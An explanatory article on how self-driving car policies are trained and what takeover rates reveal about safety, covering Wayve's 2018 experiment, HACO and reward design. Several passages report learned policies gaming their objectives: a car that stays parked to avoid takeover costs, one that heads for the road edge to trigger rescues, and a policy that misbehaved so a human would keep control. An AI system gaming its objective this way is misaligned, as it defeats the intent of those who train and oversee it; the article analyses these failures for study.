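# Training objectives for self-driving cars and what takeover rates show about safety

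## How a driving policy is trained and what counts as a takeover

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. In recent designs, much of that software is a neural network. Engineers train the network by adjusting its millions of internal numbers until its driving scores well on an objective, rather than writing rules for every junction. The objective may be closeness to recorded human driving, progress without collisions in a simulator, or anything else a computer can calculate.

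Many self-driving cars still carry a person who watches the road and can take control. A takeover occurs when that person takes control. The takeover rate is the number of takeovers per distance driven, though companies often report the inverse, miles per takeover. A falling rate may suggest that the car could soon drive without anyone ready to help, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the car learned to do and why people took over.

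### From sensors to steering

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai under human supervision. Seven cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a network of about 140 million parameters. The network merges images and laser points into a single view from above, locates other road users, predicts their motion and draws the lanes. It then generates 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, each made of 60 points spaced a tenth of a second apart. Another part of the network gives each path a confidence score, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The system replans ten times a second, so the car drives only the first stretch of each chosen path.

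A driving policy is the function that turns what the car senses into a driving action or a planned path. One common approach is to score candidate paths. Another is for the network to directly output a steering angle and an acceleration, which the car carries out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also describes policies that pick from a short list of manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane or yielding, and leave the steering to a conventional controller.

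*SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the scoring approach in its plainest form. Its designers fix a vocabulary $\mathcal{T}$ of possible paths in advance. Given the sensor readings $o_t$, a scorer $s$ rates every path $\tau$ in the vocabulary, and the car drives the one with the highest score:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t)$$

The car that Ren and colleagues describe works in much the same way, except that it generates its 32 paths anew for each scene.

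The choice of path then depends on what the scorer learned to prefer. It can learn to favour paths close to the one a human drove, but closeness is a rough guide to quality, because a path half a metre from the human's may clip a cyclist and a very different path may be good. *PlanWAM* (2026) therefore runs every candidate path through a simulator, which rates it on measures such as collisions and time to collision, and trains the scorer to predict those ratings.

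Another advantage of a planned path is that a separate system can check it before the car follows it. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes an onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo contrasts this with a single network that goes straight from pixels to steering, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports its warning that competitors increasingly rely on such networks. Although this is Waymo's account of its own rivals, takeover counts do reflect the policy and its checker together wherever such a layer exists.

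### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a policy improves by acting and seeing what follows, has a standard vocabulary. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the car's speed and position, the road, the other road users, the route. A car never senses all of it, since a parked van may hide a child, so in practice the policy works from an observation of the state. The *action* is what the policy does next. After each action the learning system receives a number, the *reward*, which might be positive for progress and sharply negative for a collision. The sum of the rewards over a drive is the *return*, and training aims at the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

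$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the drive, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the drives the policy might produce, since traffic differs each time. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, unless $\gamma = 1$, which makes the formula a plain sum. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds ahead gets about 37% of its full weight, and one a minute ahead gets about 0.24%. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, and two teams that use the same reward but different values of $\gamma$ can end up with cars that drive differently.

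*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a difficulty specific to long tasks such as driving. Much of a drive's value becomes clear only at the end, when the car has or hasn't arrived, and it is hard to work out which of several thousand earlier actions contributed to that outcome. Designers are tempted to add small rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, but these rewards can teach bad driving.

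### Learning by copying and learning by trial

Imitation learning needs no reward. The network produces a path for each recorded moment, and training moves that path closer to the one the human drove. The recordings come from competent drivers, who seldom let a car drift towards the kerb. When the policy drives for itself, a small steering error takes the car slightly outside the recorded situations, where the network has fewer examples and makes more errors, which take the car further outside. Suppose, as a worst case, that the policy goes wrong at any step with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and never recovers. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is then roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, against $\varepsilon T$ for a policy that recovers at once. At ten decisions a second and one error in 10,000, a minute of driving has on average 18 bad steps without recovery and 0.06 with it.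 The usual remedy is to collect correct answers for the situations the policy gets into. Ren and colleagues cite two methods that do this. DAgger has an expert label those situations, and HG-DAgger gathers the corrections from human takeovers.

An RL policy learns from its own mistakes, but it has to be allowed to make them. Early in training it may steer almost at random, so it can't be trained on a street without safeguards. One option is a simulator. Li and colleagues note that learning by free trial and error tends to need a great deal of experience and a faithful training environment. Replayed recordings of traffic aren't faithful enough because, as Waymo points out, the other vehicles don't respond to the car. If the car brakes to let a lorry merge, the recorded lorry still does what it did originally. Another option is a real car with a human guard who takes over before harm is done.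 This provides real experience, but slowly, and the policy meets only as much danger as the guard allows. RL can also use a fixed log without any driving, but its estimates become unreliable wherever the new policy would depart from the behaviour in the log.

Companies now mix these methods. According to Ren and colleagues, most systems that use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path begin with imitation, and a growing body of work adds post-training, meaning further training of a policy that already drives. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar shift. The company once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. In what Waymo calls an inner loop, RL trains the policy in simulation with rewards and penalties. In an outer loop, a learned evaluator called the Critic flags poor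 driving by the real fleet, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and the revised policy goes through simulation and a safety review before release. This is Waymo's own account, and it gives no figures for how much each loop contributes. The driver, the simulator and the Critic also share one underlying model, so they may share blind spots.

### Scenarios

Simulated training and testing both use scenarios, which are short traffic situations described in enough detail to replay or simulate. A scenario specifies the road layout, where everyone is, how fast they are going and what they do over the next few seconds. Waymo (2026) shows one in which its car evades a wrong-way vehicle. The clip begins with a real event and continues with camera and lidar images from a generative model.

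Dangerous scenarios are scarce in driving logs because most traffic is uneventful and good drivers slow down early, so the log shows a gentle deceleration where a worse driver would have had a near miss. In a supervised car, the takeover ends the scene just as it becomes instructive. More miles of the same kind mostly add examples of what the policy can already do, so developers build scenario libraries and worry about their coverage, meaning how much of the variety of road situations they represent.

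### What people take over for

A takeover is a human assuming control from the driving system. *Disengagement* is California's regulatory term for the end of autonomous mode, and the two do not always coincide. Until the state replaced the rule in 2026, the California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies testing self-driving cars to report each deactivation that followed a detected failure of the technology or was needed for safety. The system could initiate a deactivation without any human action. As worded, the rule did not require a report when a test driver took the wheel only to choose another street.

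The two events can also happen at different times. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance. Among the takeovers they analyzed in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began while the system was still engaged. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, but a log that records only the moment of disengagement doesn't show whether the driver or the system acted first.

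Reasons for taking over vary a great deal, and a bare count hides them:

- **Danger.** Without the takeover a collision was likely. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases that their screening had marked as safety-critical; in 43% the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in.
- **Comfort.** The car brakes harshly or dithers at a junction, and the person on board has had enough, though nothing would have been hit.
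- **Navigation.** The car drives safely and goes the wrong way. In the logs of Ren and colleagues this was the largest group, at 35.8%.
- **No fault of the policy.** The driver wants to stop somewhere, or misjudges a plan that was fine.

A raw count can need a lot of sorting. Wang and Zhou kept only 6,206 of 16,446 events after setting aside those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or make a stop that the system could not make, along with some whose context was unclear. The other large groups in Ren and colleagues' logs, lane changes (33.5%) and obstacle avoidance (22.3%), do not fit the list above, since a bad lane change can be dangerous or merely annoying. Often nobody can determine which it was, because the takeover prevented the outcome that would have settled the question, and reviewers must rely on simulation or their own judgement.

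### With and without a human ready

In supervised operation a human in the car is ready to take over, while driverless operation has no such person. The best-known classification of driving automation, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), instead divides systems mainly by whether they perform the complete driving task. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the whole task, though a Level 3 system may still call on a person to take over. Within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds its makers intend it for), a Level 4 system must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. Level 5 has no such limits.

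The level describes what the makers designed the system to do, regardless of who is in the car. *Order to Adopt*, the text of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, states that a person monitoring the vehicle does not change its classification, and it requires companies to get separate permits for testing with and without a driver. The miles a Level 4 car drives with a test driver in the seat are therefore supervised miles.

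Danger can continue after a supervisor brakes. In 2,031 of Wang and Zhou's events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. A driverless car has to handle those seconds without a supervisor on board, though it may have remote help. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance. A count of takeovers by people in the car would not include help from either.

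Public mileage figures do not always separate supervised from unsupervised driving. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis passed one million miles without supervision in September, while those in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a safety monitor. In December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, and in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not tell whether the total included supervised miles.

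### Three uses of one number

As a **training signal**, a takeover marks the preceding seconds as bad driving, or the human's driving afterwards as worth copying. For this purpose, the accuracy of each label matters much more than the takeover rate, because a policy that copies late corrections learns to correct late. Ren and colleagues stress that many labels are wrong, since drivers also take over late or without need.

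Engineers can use the takeover rate as a development target, to judge whether this month's software is better than last month's. Knox and colleagues observe that any performance metric ranks policies, and that even a perfect optimiser, whether a machine or a team of people, is only as good as the metric it optimises. A team can lower its takeover rate by fixing mistakes, but also by using easier routes, more tolerant test drivers or a policy so timid that nobody feels the need to step in. Comparing versions is still informative when the roads and drivers are the same.

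A takeover rate has to show far more when it supports a **public claim about safety**, because the audience wants to know how the car would drive on its own, perhaps compared with another company's car. California published such figures for years. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the California DMV wrote that it had dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Waymo, which has the most driverless miles and so benefits from this view, goes further and holds that no number of supervised miles can replace driverless ones.

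A car can go twice as far between takeovers without becoming any safer, even when every takeover is counted honestly. Suppose a car goes 10,000 miles per takeover, and one takeover in a hundred prevents a crash. Without the human, the car would crash once per million miles. Now suppose the developer fixes the navigation, which eliminates half of all takeovers, none of which had prevented a crash. The car now goes 20,000 miles per takeover, but one takeover in fifty prevents a crash, so without the human it would still crash once per million miles.

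## Wayve, 2018: distance driven before a takeover as the reward

In 2018 a small electric car learned to follow a lane on a private road, and its only reward was the distance it drove before its safety driver took over. No other case ties the training objective so directly to takeovers. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) presents the experiment as the first use of deep reinforcement learning (RL with a neural network as the policy) to drive a real car. It was also the first technical demonstration by Wayve, the company Alex Kendall had co-founded a year earlier.

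In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI reused the title of Wayve's 2018 paper, *Learning to Drive in a Day*. KE:SAI's paper describes a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on one machine with eight data-centre GPUs. The 2018 network had four small image-processing layers and one further layer of eight units, and it trained on the car's own computer in less than forty minutes.

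### The reward

At each step, the reward is the car's forward speed. An episode, meaning one attempt at driving, ends when the safety driver takes control. Speed added up over time is distance, so the plain sum of the rewards is proportional to the distance driven before the takeover. The takeover carries no penalty beyond the loss of the reward the car would have received by driving further.

Kendall and colleagues rewarded the car for the distance it drove before the safety driver took over. This reward needs no map or lane detector, because the safety driver decides what counts as failure. They also considered the usual alternative, a reward for staying close to the centre of the lane. That reward needs software to find the lane, and it builds in a designer's idea of good driving.

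The driver's standards therefore become part of the objective. In a simulator, where the researchers chose the rule for ending an episode, ending episodes early produced better policies. A stricter driver would presumably have the same effect on the road, and would also take over more often while the car was learning.

### How the car learned from a takeover

The learning algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG). Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) had tested it in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* on more than 20 simulated tasks, including a racing game in which some training runs produced a policy that could complete a lap and others failed. DDPG suits driving because it handles continuous actions. Earlier methods chose from a short list of actions, and when Kendall and colleagues tried such a list in simulation, the car drove jerkily.

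DDPG trains two networks together. The *actor* $\mu$ is the policy. The *critic* $Q$ estimates the return that will follow if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then drives as the actor would. Training goes like this:

1. The actor receives the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle, and outputs a new steering angle and a target speed. The software adds random noise to both, so that the car tries actions the actor would not have chosen. Stronger noise explores more, but the safety driver finds it harder to anticipate.
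2. The car carries out the action. The software stores the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag $d$, which is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps. Kendall and colleagues drew more often the steps on which the critic had been most wrong. For each one it calculates a target for the critic:

$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1-d_{t+1})\,Q'\big(s_{t+1}, \mu'(s_{t+1})\big)$$

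4. The critic's weights change so that $Q(s_t, a_t)$ moves closer to $y_t$.
5. The actor's weights change so that its action moves in whichever direction the critic rates higher.
6. $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slow-moving copies of the two networks, and they now shift slightly towards the originals. Without them the critic would be chasing a target that jumps whenever it learns, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that training then often went badly.

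The flag $d$ is the only information the algorithm gets about a takeover, so it has no data on what the human did after taking the wheel. When $d = 1$, the second term of the target disappears and the critic learns to predict no further reward. Over many updates, the low value spreads back to the steps before the takeover, and the actor learns to avoid them.

### A quarter of a kilometre

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seater, with one camera on the roof, and it drove on a 250-metre stretch of road. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver waited until the car had left the lane and could not recover, then steered it back to the centre, which took about ten seconds. Meanwhile, the computer ran 250 updates on batches of 64 stored steps, which took about 25 seconds, and then the car tried again. In test runs, the researchers switched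 off both the noise and the learning.

Wayve compared four policies. One acted at random, and one drove straight ahead at constant speed. A third learned from raw camera pixels. The fourth learned from images compressed by a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces a picture to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the original. The paper reports the best run of each policy and calls takeovers "disengagements".

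| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Disengagements in test | Metres per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | none | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | not given |

The first two figures in the last column, but not the third, are 250 metres divided by the number of takeovers. The third is presumably the distance the car had covered when the driver stepped in.

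The straight-ahead policy is a useful check because it shows that the road bent enough to need steering. The network also learned quickly from random weights, although the fifteen minutes exclude the work done in simulation to choose the algorithm's settings.

The result is weak evidence of reliability. The researchers tested the car on the road where it had trained, and a clean run of 250 metres is compatible with a high takeover rate. If takeovers came at random, a car that averaged one every 83 metres would still complete 250 metres without a takeover about one time in twenty, and choosing the best of several runs makes a clean run by chance more likely. Kendall and colleagues presented the experiment as proof that the method could work at all, and one good run is enough to show that.

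### What the reward left out

The safety driver sometimes had to end an episode because other drivers needed the road, which had nothing to do with the car's steering. The researchers had an "undo" command for these cases that restored the network to its state before the episode. This was sensible because the car would otherwise have learned that a good position in the lane leads to failure, but it also meant that the policy learned nothing from its encounters with other traffic.

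The reward also took no account of a destination, so the car had no incentive to follow a particular route. Kendall and colleagues noted that it might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. A policy that always turned left could have a very low takeover rate. They suggested making the reward depend on a navigation command, but left that for later work.

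The reward also did not depend on the kind of takeover. A takeover would end the episode in the same way whether the car was drifting towards a verge or a pedestrian. This hardly mattered on an empty road at 10 km/h.

### One second ahead

Kendall and colleagues write that the value of a state corresponds to the average distance the car will travel before a failure, but it doesn't, because their discount factor of 0.9 gives later metres less weight. Their diagram of the control software shows ten cycles a second. If each cycle is one step, a reward one second ahead has 35% of its full weight, one two seconds ahead has 12%, and one five seconds ahead has 0.5%. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective horizon for a discount factor $\gamma$ as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Here that is ten steps, or one second, in which a car moving at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres.

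For a car that moves at constant speed $v$ until a takeover after $n$ steps, the return is

$$G_n = v\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.9^k = 10v\,(1-0.9^n)$$

The objective the algorithm actually used can be at most $10v$, and a drive that ends in a takeover after five seconds, or 14 metres, already reaches 99.5% of that. Driving the whole 250 metres is therefore only about half a per cent better than driving 14 by this objective, though it is 18 times as good by the stated aim.

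Under this objective, a car that needs a takeover after 2.3 seconds earns slightly more reward than a car that never needs one, if the first drives 10% faster. The 10 km/h limit left little room for this in the experiment, but the objective permits it.

The discount factor's short horizon probably helped. In lane following at this speed, a bad steering angle takes the car out of its lane within a second or two, so the cause of a takeover is nearly always recent, and ignoring rewards far in the future removes a lot of noise. At a junction, however, trouble may arrive five seconds after the car decides to pull out. To teach the car from such cases, a team would have to raise the discount factor and accept slower learning.

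### Why the signal fades

Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the car improves and needs fewer takeovers. Part of the problem is a shortage of examples. At ten steps a second, a car that travels at 10 km/h and needs a takeover every 7.35 metres produces one about every 26 steps, while a car that averages 30 miles an hour and 10,000 miles per takeover produces one every 12 million steps. Sampling the surprising steps more often makes better use of the takeovers already stored, but it can't supply new ones.

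The return also levels off as takeovers become rarer. Suppose a car travels at 10 km/h and has the same small chance of a takeover at every step. If it averages 143 metres per takeover, its expected return is already 98.3% of the maximum. At a kilometre per takeover, it is 99.75%. Making the car seven times as reliable raises the objective by about 1.5%, the same gain as driving 1.5% faster. Long before takeovers are rare enough for a public road, reducing them further barely raises the objective.

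A designer can respond by penalizing each failure, as HACO, a method from 2022, does with every takeover. A moderate penalty may be enough for takeovers because they are fairly common, but the penalty for crashes has to be very large.

### The price of a rare crash

Two years before the Wayve experiment, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) showed that a penalty for accidents can have little effect on training when accidents are very rare. In the paper's example, a drive has a return of $-r$ if it ends in an accident, which happens with probability $p$, and between −1 and 1 otherwise. Accidents then contribute $-pr$ to the expected return. If $r$ is much smaller than $1/p$, this term is negligible, and training may favour a reckless policy that finishes its manoeuvres a little more often.

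Suppose a car that tries to overtake gets a return of 1 for completing the manoeuvre and 0 for staying behind. A cautious policy completes 90% of its attempts and never crashes. A reckless one completes 95% and crashes once in a million attempts, so $p = 10^{-6}$. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the expected returns are 0.90 and 0.949, so the reckless policy scores higher. The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 50,000. If the penalty is set to $r = 1/p$, which is one million here, the reckless policy's expected return falls to −0.05, well below the cautious policy's 0.90.

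In training, though, nobody knows the expected return. The algorithm estimates it from a sample of drives, and the penalty that makes crashes matter also makes the estimate unstable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return $R$ is at least

$$(p-p^2)\,r^2 - 2p(1-p)\,r - (1-p)^2 \approx p\,r^2$$

where the approximation holds for penalties of $1/p$ or more. Setting $r = 1/p$ gives a variance of about $1/p$. In the overtaking example that is a million, so the standard deviation is 1,000, on a task where an ordinary attempt earns 0 or 1.

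Suppose the developers try the reckless policy 100,000 times. There is about a 90% chance that they see no crash, in which case the policy averages 0.95 and looks better than the cautious one, which averages 0.90. If they see one crash, the reckless policy's average drops to about −9. Both estimates are far from the reckless policy's true average of −0.05. The developers would need about four million attempts, with about four crashes among them, to reduce the standard error to 0.5, roughly half the gap between the two policies.

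Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a stricter target, an accident probability of one in a billion. Their example of a difficult merge lasts about 25 seconds, so one car driving nonstop would need nearly 800 years to complete a billion attempts, with one accident on average. A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, but they argue that this only shifts the difficulty to estimating the baseline, which depends on the same rare accidents.

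The argument is sound for a system that learns about accidents only by having them. Developers can avoid that assumption by making dangerous situations more common in simulation than on the road, as later work on scenario libraries does. Takeovers also avoid it, because they mark danger before a crash and happen far more often than crashes. But this advantage shrinks as the policy improves and takeovers become rarer. A reward like Wayve's keeps the variance low by penalizing failure only slightly, so rare failures barely affect training.

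### Taking safety out of the objective

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' remedy is to stop relying on the reward to prevent crashes. They split the policy in two. A learned part chooses what they call Desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each other vehicle. A planner that involves no learning then looks for the path that best fits those Desires while obeying fixed rules. The path must stay on the roadway and must not come close to where another vehicle will be at about the same moment. The learned part can then train on outcomes that occur all the time, such as whether a merge succeeded and how smooth it was.

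Higher-level decisions such as "change lane" also let the policy learn the finer decisions from stretches of two or three seconds. The full 25-second merge takes about 250 steps, and the variance grows with the number of steps.

The paper's claim that the fixed rules guarantee safety is too strong. The planner compares the car's path with the *predicted* paths of other vehicles, so the car can crash while following the rules exactly if a prediction is wrong or the sensors miss a cyclist. The trial of the method relied on proprietary software, and the paper calls it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment and gives no crash counts.

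Companies still disagree about this division of labour. Waymo's onboard layer works on a similar principle, but Wayve's vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, objects in TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its programmers did not foresee. Both companies could be right, because a rule against hitting things is easy to justify but hard to write for every case.

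### How Wayve trains now

Wayve soon stopped relying on takeovers alone. *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a system that learned to follow a route through city traffic by imitating 30 hours of human driving. Wayve still listed takeovers as a useful signal, along with the human's corrections, which the 2018 algorithm had discarded. The company concluded that a robust policy must learn from both demonstrations and mistakes.

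By 2025 Wayve was working at a much larger scale. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall describes one large base model that Wayve adapts to each manufacturer's cars. Wayve gets data from dashcams, commercial fleets and carmakers, searches them for unusual events and scenarios its system handles badly, and concentrates training on those. This is one way to deal with the fading signal, since the developers look for failures instead of waiting for a safety driver to encounter them. For events too rare or dangerous to record, the company generates synthetic video with a model called GAIA, as Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports. James (2025) describes the latest version, GAIA-3, a 15-billion-parameter model that Wayve built mainly for testing its driving system.

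Wayve's cars began carrying paying passengers in London through Uber in September 2026, on rides that Wayve (2026) calls supervised. Before the launch, Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice-president of operations, told Ziady (2026) in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London this summer* that supervised driving would give the company a track record on which to base its safety case for removing the drivers. She gave no firm date for removing them.

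## HACO, 2022: each takeover as a cost

The 2018 Wayve algorithm registered that the safety driver had taken over but discarded what the driver did next. In Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a person watches a simulated car and takes over when needed, and the policy trains on both the takeovers and the human's driving during them. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) gave the policy no reward from the simulator, so it was neither rewarded for progress nor penalized for crashes.

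The human sits at a steering wheel with pedals and presses a paddle to take over. The policy outputs steering and acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. Its inputs are the car's speed and heading, its distance from the road's edges, directions to the destination and 240 simulated lidar distances. During a takeover, the policy keeps proposing actions, but the simulator carries out only the human's. For every moment of the takeover, the software stores both the policy's proposal $a_n$ and the human's action $a_h$.

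### The three terms

Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

**A learned value.** In ordinary RL, $Q$ estimates future reward. HACO has no reward to estimate, so it builds $Q$ from comparisons, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,I\,\big(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\big)\big]$$

where $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. This raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the policy's. A second update works like the critic's update in Wayve's algorithm with the reward removed: it moves the value of each action towards the discounted value of what follows. Preferences that begin in takeovers thereby spread to the moments before them.

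The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices. Rewarding it keeps the policy trying different actions, and the person rules out the dangerous ones.

$Q^{\text{int}}$ is the expected sum of future takeover costs, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The simulation and, apparently, Wayve's car both ran at about ten steps a second, so a takeover several seconds ahead counts for far more in HACO than it did under Wayve's factor of 0.9.

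The cost of a single takeover depends on how far the two actions disagree:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. If the human brakes hard in a straight line, the cost is 2, the maximum, when the policy's action was to accelerate in a straight line, 1 when it was to steer without braking or accelerating, and 0 when it was to brake in a straight line. Cosine similarity ignores size, so a policy that brakes lightly when the human brakes hard also incurs no cost, and only the first term can train it to brake harder.

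HACO applies this cost only on the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the action at that step is the one the human rejected. On later steps the human is driving, and the policy's proposals no longer affect where the car goes. The objective therefore discourages the policy from triggering takeovers but does not account for how long they last, so a half-minute rescue can incur the same cost as a brief nudge.

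### Fifty minutes of training

The MetaDrive simulator generates road layouts and fills them with traffic, cones and warning triangles. Li and colleagues trained on 50 scenes and tested on 50 others without a human supervisor. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the human drove for an average of 8,316 of those steps, or roughly 14 minutes.

The comparison included two standard RL algorithms, SAC and PPO, which did receive the simulator's reward and a penalty for collisions. It also included two imitation methods that learn from takeovers, HG-DAgger and IWR. Recorded human driving made up 30,000 of their 50,000 steps. A safety violation is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle, and success means reaching the destination.

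| Driver | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | none | none | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 0.04 |

HACO had fewer training violations than SAC mostly because it needed only a thirty-third as many training steps. Its violation rate was also lower, at about 1.0 per thousand steps compared with 2.8 for SAC, but that is less than a threefold difference, and a person was driving for over a quarter of the time during HACO's training.

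The share of steps under human control fell as HACO trained. But when the car drove without the supervisor, it had five times as many violations per drive as the human and failed to reach its destination on 17% of drives. Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the risk during training, which depends on how often the human acts unsafely, how often they miss an unsafe action and how much freedom they allow the policy. The bound applies to the human and the policy together, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe on its own.

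Some of the evidence is limited. Each experiment involved only one person. Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times but ran the ablations, in which they changed or removed one part of the method, only once. The results also depend heavily on the person's habits. In one ablation, the supervisor took over less often and for longer each time, and test success fell to 0.397.

### The parked car

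Another ablation replaced the cosine cost with a flat cost of 1 for each takeover. In tests, the car stayed where it started.

The objective explains why. It has no reward for arriving, so a parked car gives up nothing by staying put. The expected takeover cost can't fall below zero, and a stationary car that nobody takes over achieves exactly zero. A moving car can match that only if it never needs a takeover. If it needs one every ten seconds, which is every 100 steps, its expected cost just after a takeover is

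$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.99^{100k} \approx 0.58$$

If a supervisor took over to get the stalled car moving, HACO would assign a cost only to the first step of the takeover, however far the supervisor then drove.

The first term should discourage standing still, since the human's actions include plenty of driving forward. But a flat cost adds 1 for every takeover, whether the policy was about to hit a cone or was already steering around it. The policy can reduce that cost only by avoiding takeovers, and the easiest way to do that is to stand still. Under the cosine cost, a takeover adds almost nothing when the policy's action matches the human's, so driving well also keeps the cost down.

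Wayve's reward did not have this weakness, because it was forward speed and a parked car would have earned nothing.

### The drive to the road's edge

Li and colleagues also tried removing the takeover cost. Without it, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road. A human could take over in training but not in tests, so in tests the car left the road, and again no drive succeeded.

This failure comes from the first term. Without any reward from the simulator, takeovers are the only events that directly raise the value of a driving action. The second update then passes some of that value back to the steps before the takeover. The policy therefore learns to favor situations that lead to a takeover, and heading off the road reliably causes one. Li and colleagues explain that $Q$ measures the value of the human and the policy driving together. That value is high at the road's edge because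 the human rescues the car. Restoring the takeover cost penalizes these situations.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), who include all three HACO authors, describe a simpler version of the problem in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a reward of +1 for every step the human drove, and the policy learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always be in control.

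A count of takeovers would put the parked car and the car at the road's edge at opposite extremes, though neither can drive.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports both failures again. Its method is HACO with a fourth term, a cost for manoeuvres that disturb the traffic behind. The car stayed parked when the takeover cost was flat and drove towards the boundary when there was none, with a test success rate of 0.02 in each case. This is weak confirmation, because Huang and colleagues also used a single human expert and ran each ablation once. Their figures are also remarkably close to HACO's. Both papers report a success rate of 0.397 for the supervisor who takes over less often, and single runs with different people would probably vary more than that.

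### Late reactions and misplaced blame

Li and colleagues attribute the parked car partly to human reaction time. Suppose the policy steers towards a cone and the supervisor presses the paddle half a second later. By then five steps have passed, and the policy may already be steering away. HACO assigns the cost to the action at the moment of the takeover, so a flat cost penalizes the correction. The mistake receives only a share of the cost, passed back through $Q^{\text{int}}$, and so do the harmless actions between it and the takeover. After enough such cases, the policy may learn that almost any action near an obstacle is bad.

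The cosine cost reduces this problem. The agent and the human both steer away from the cone, so their actions agree and the cost is close to zero. The correct action is therefore barely penalized, but there is also almost no cost to pass back to the earlier mistake that caused the takeover.

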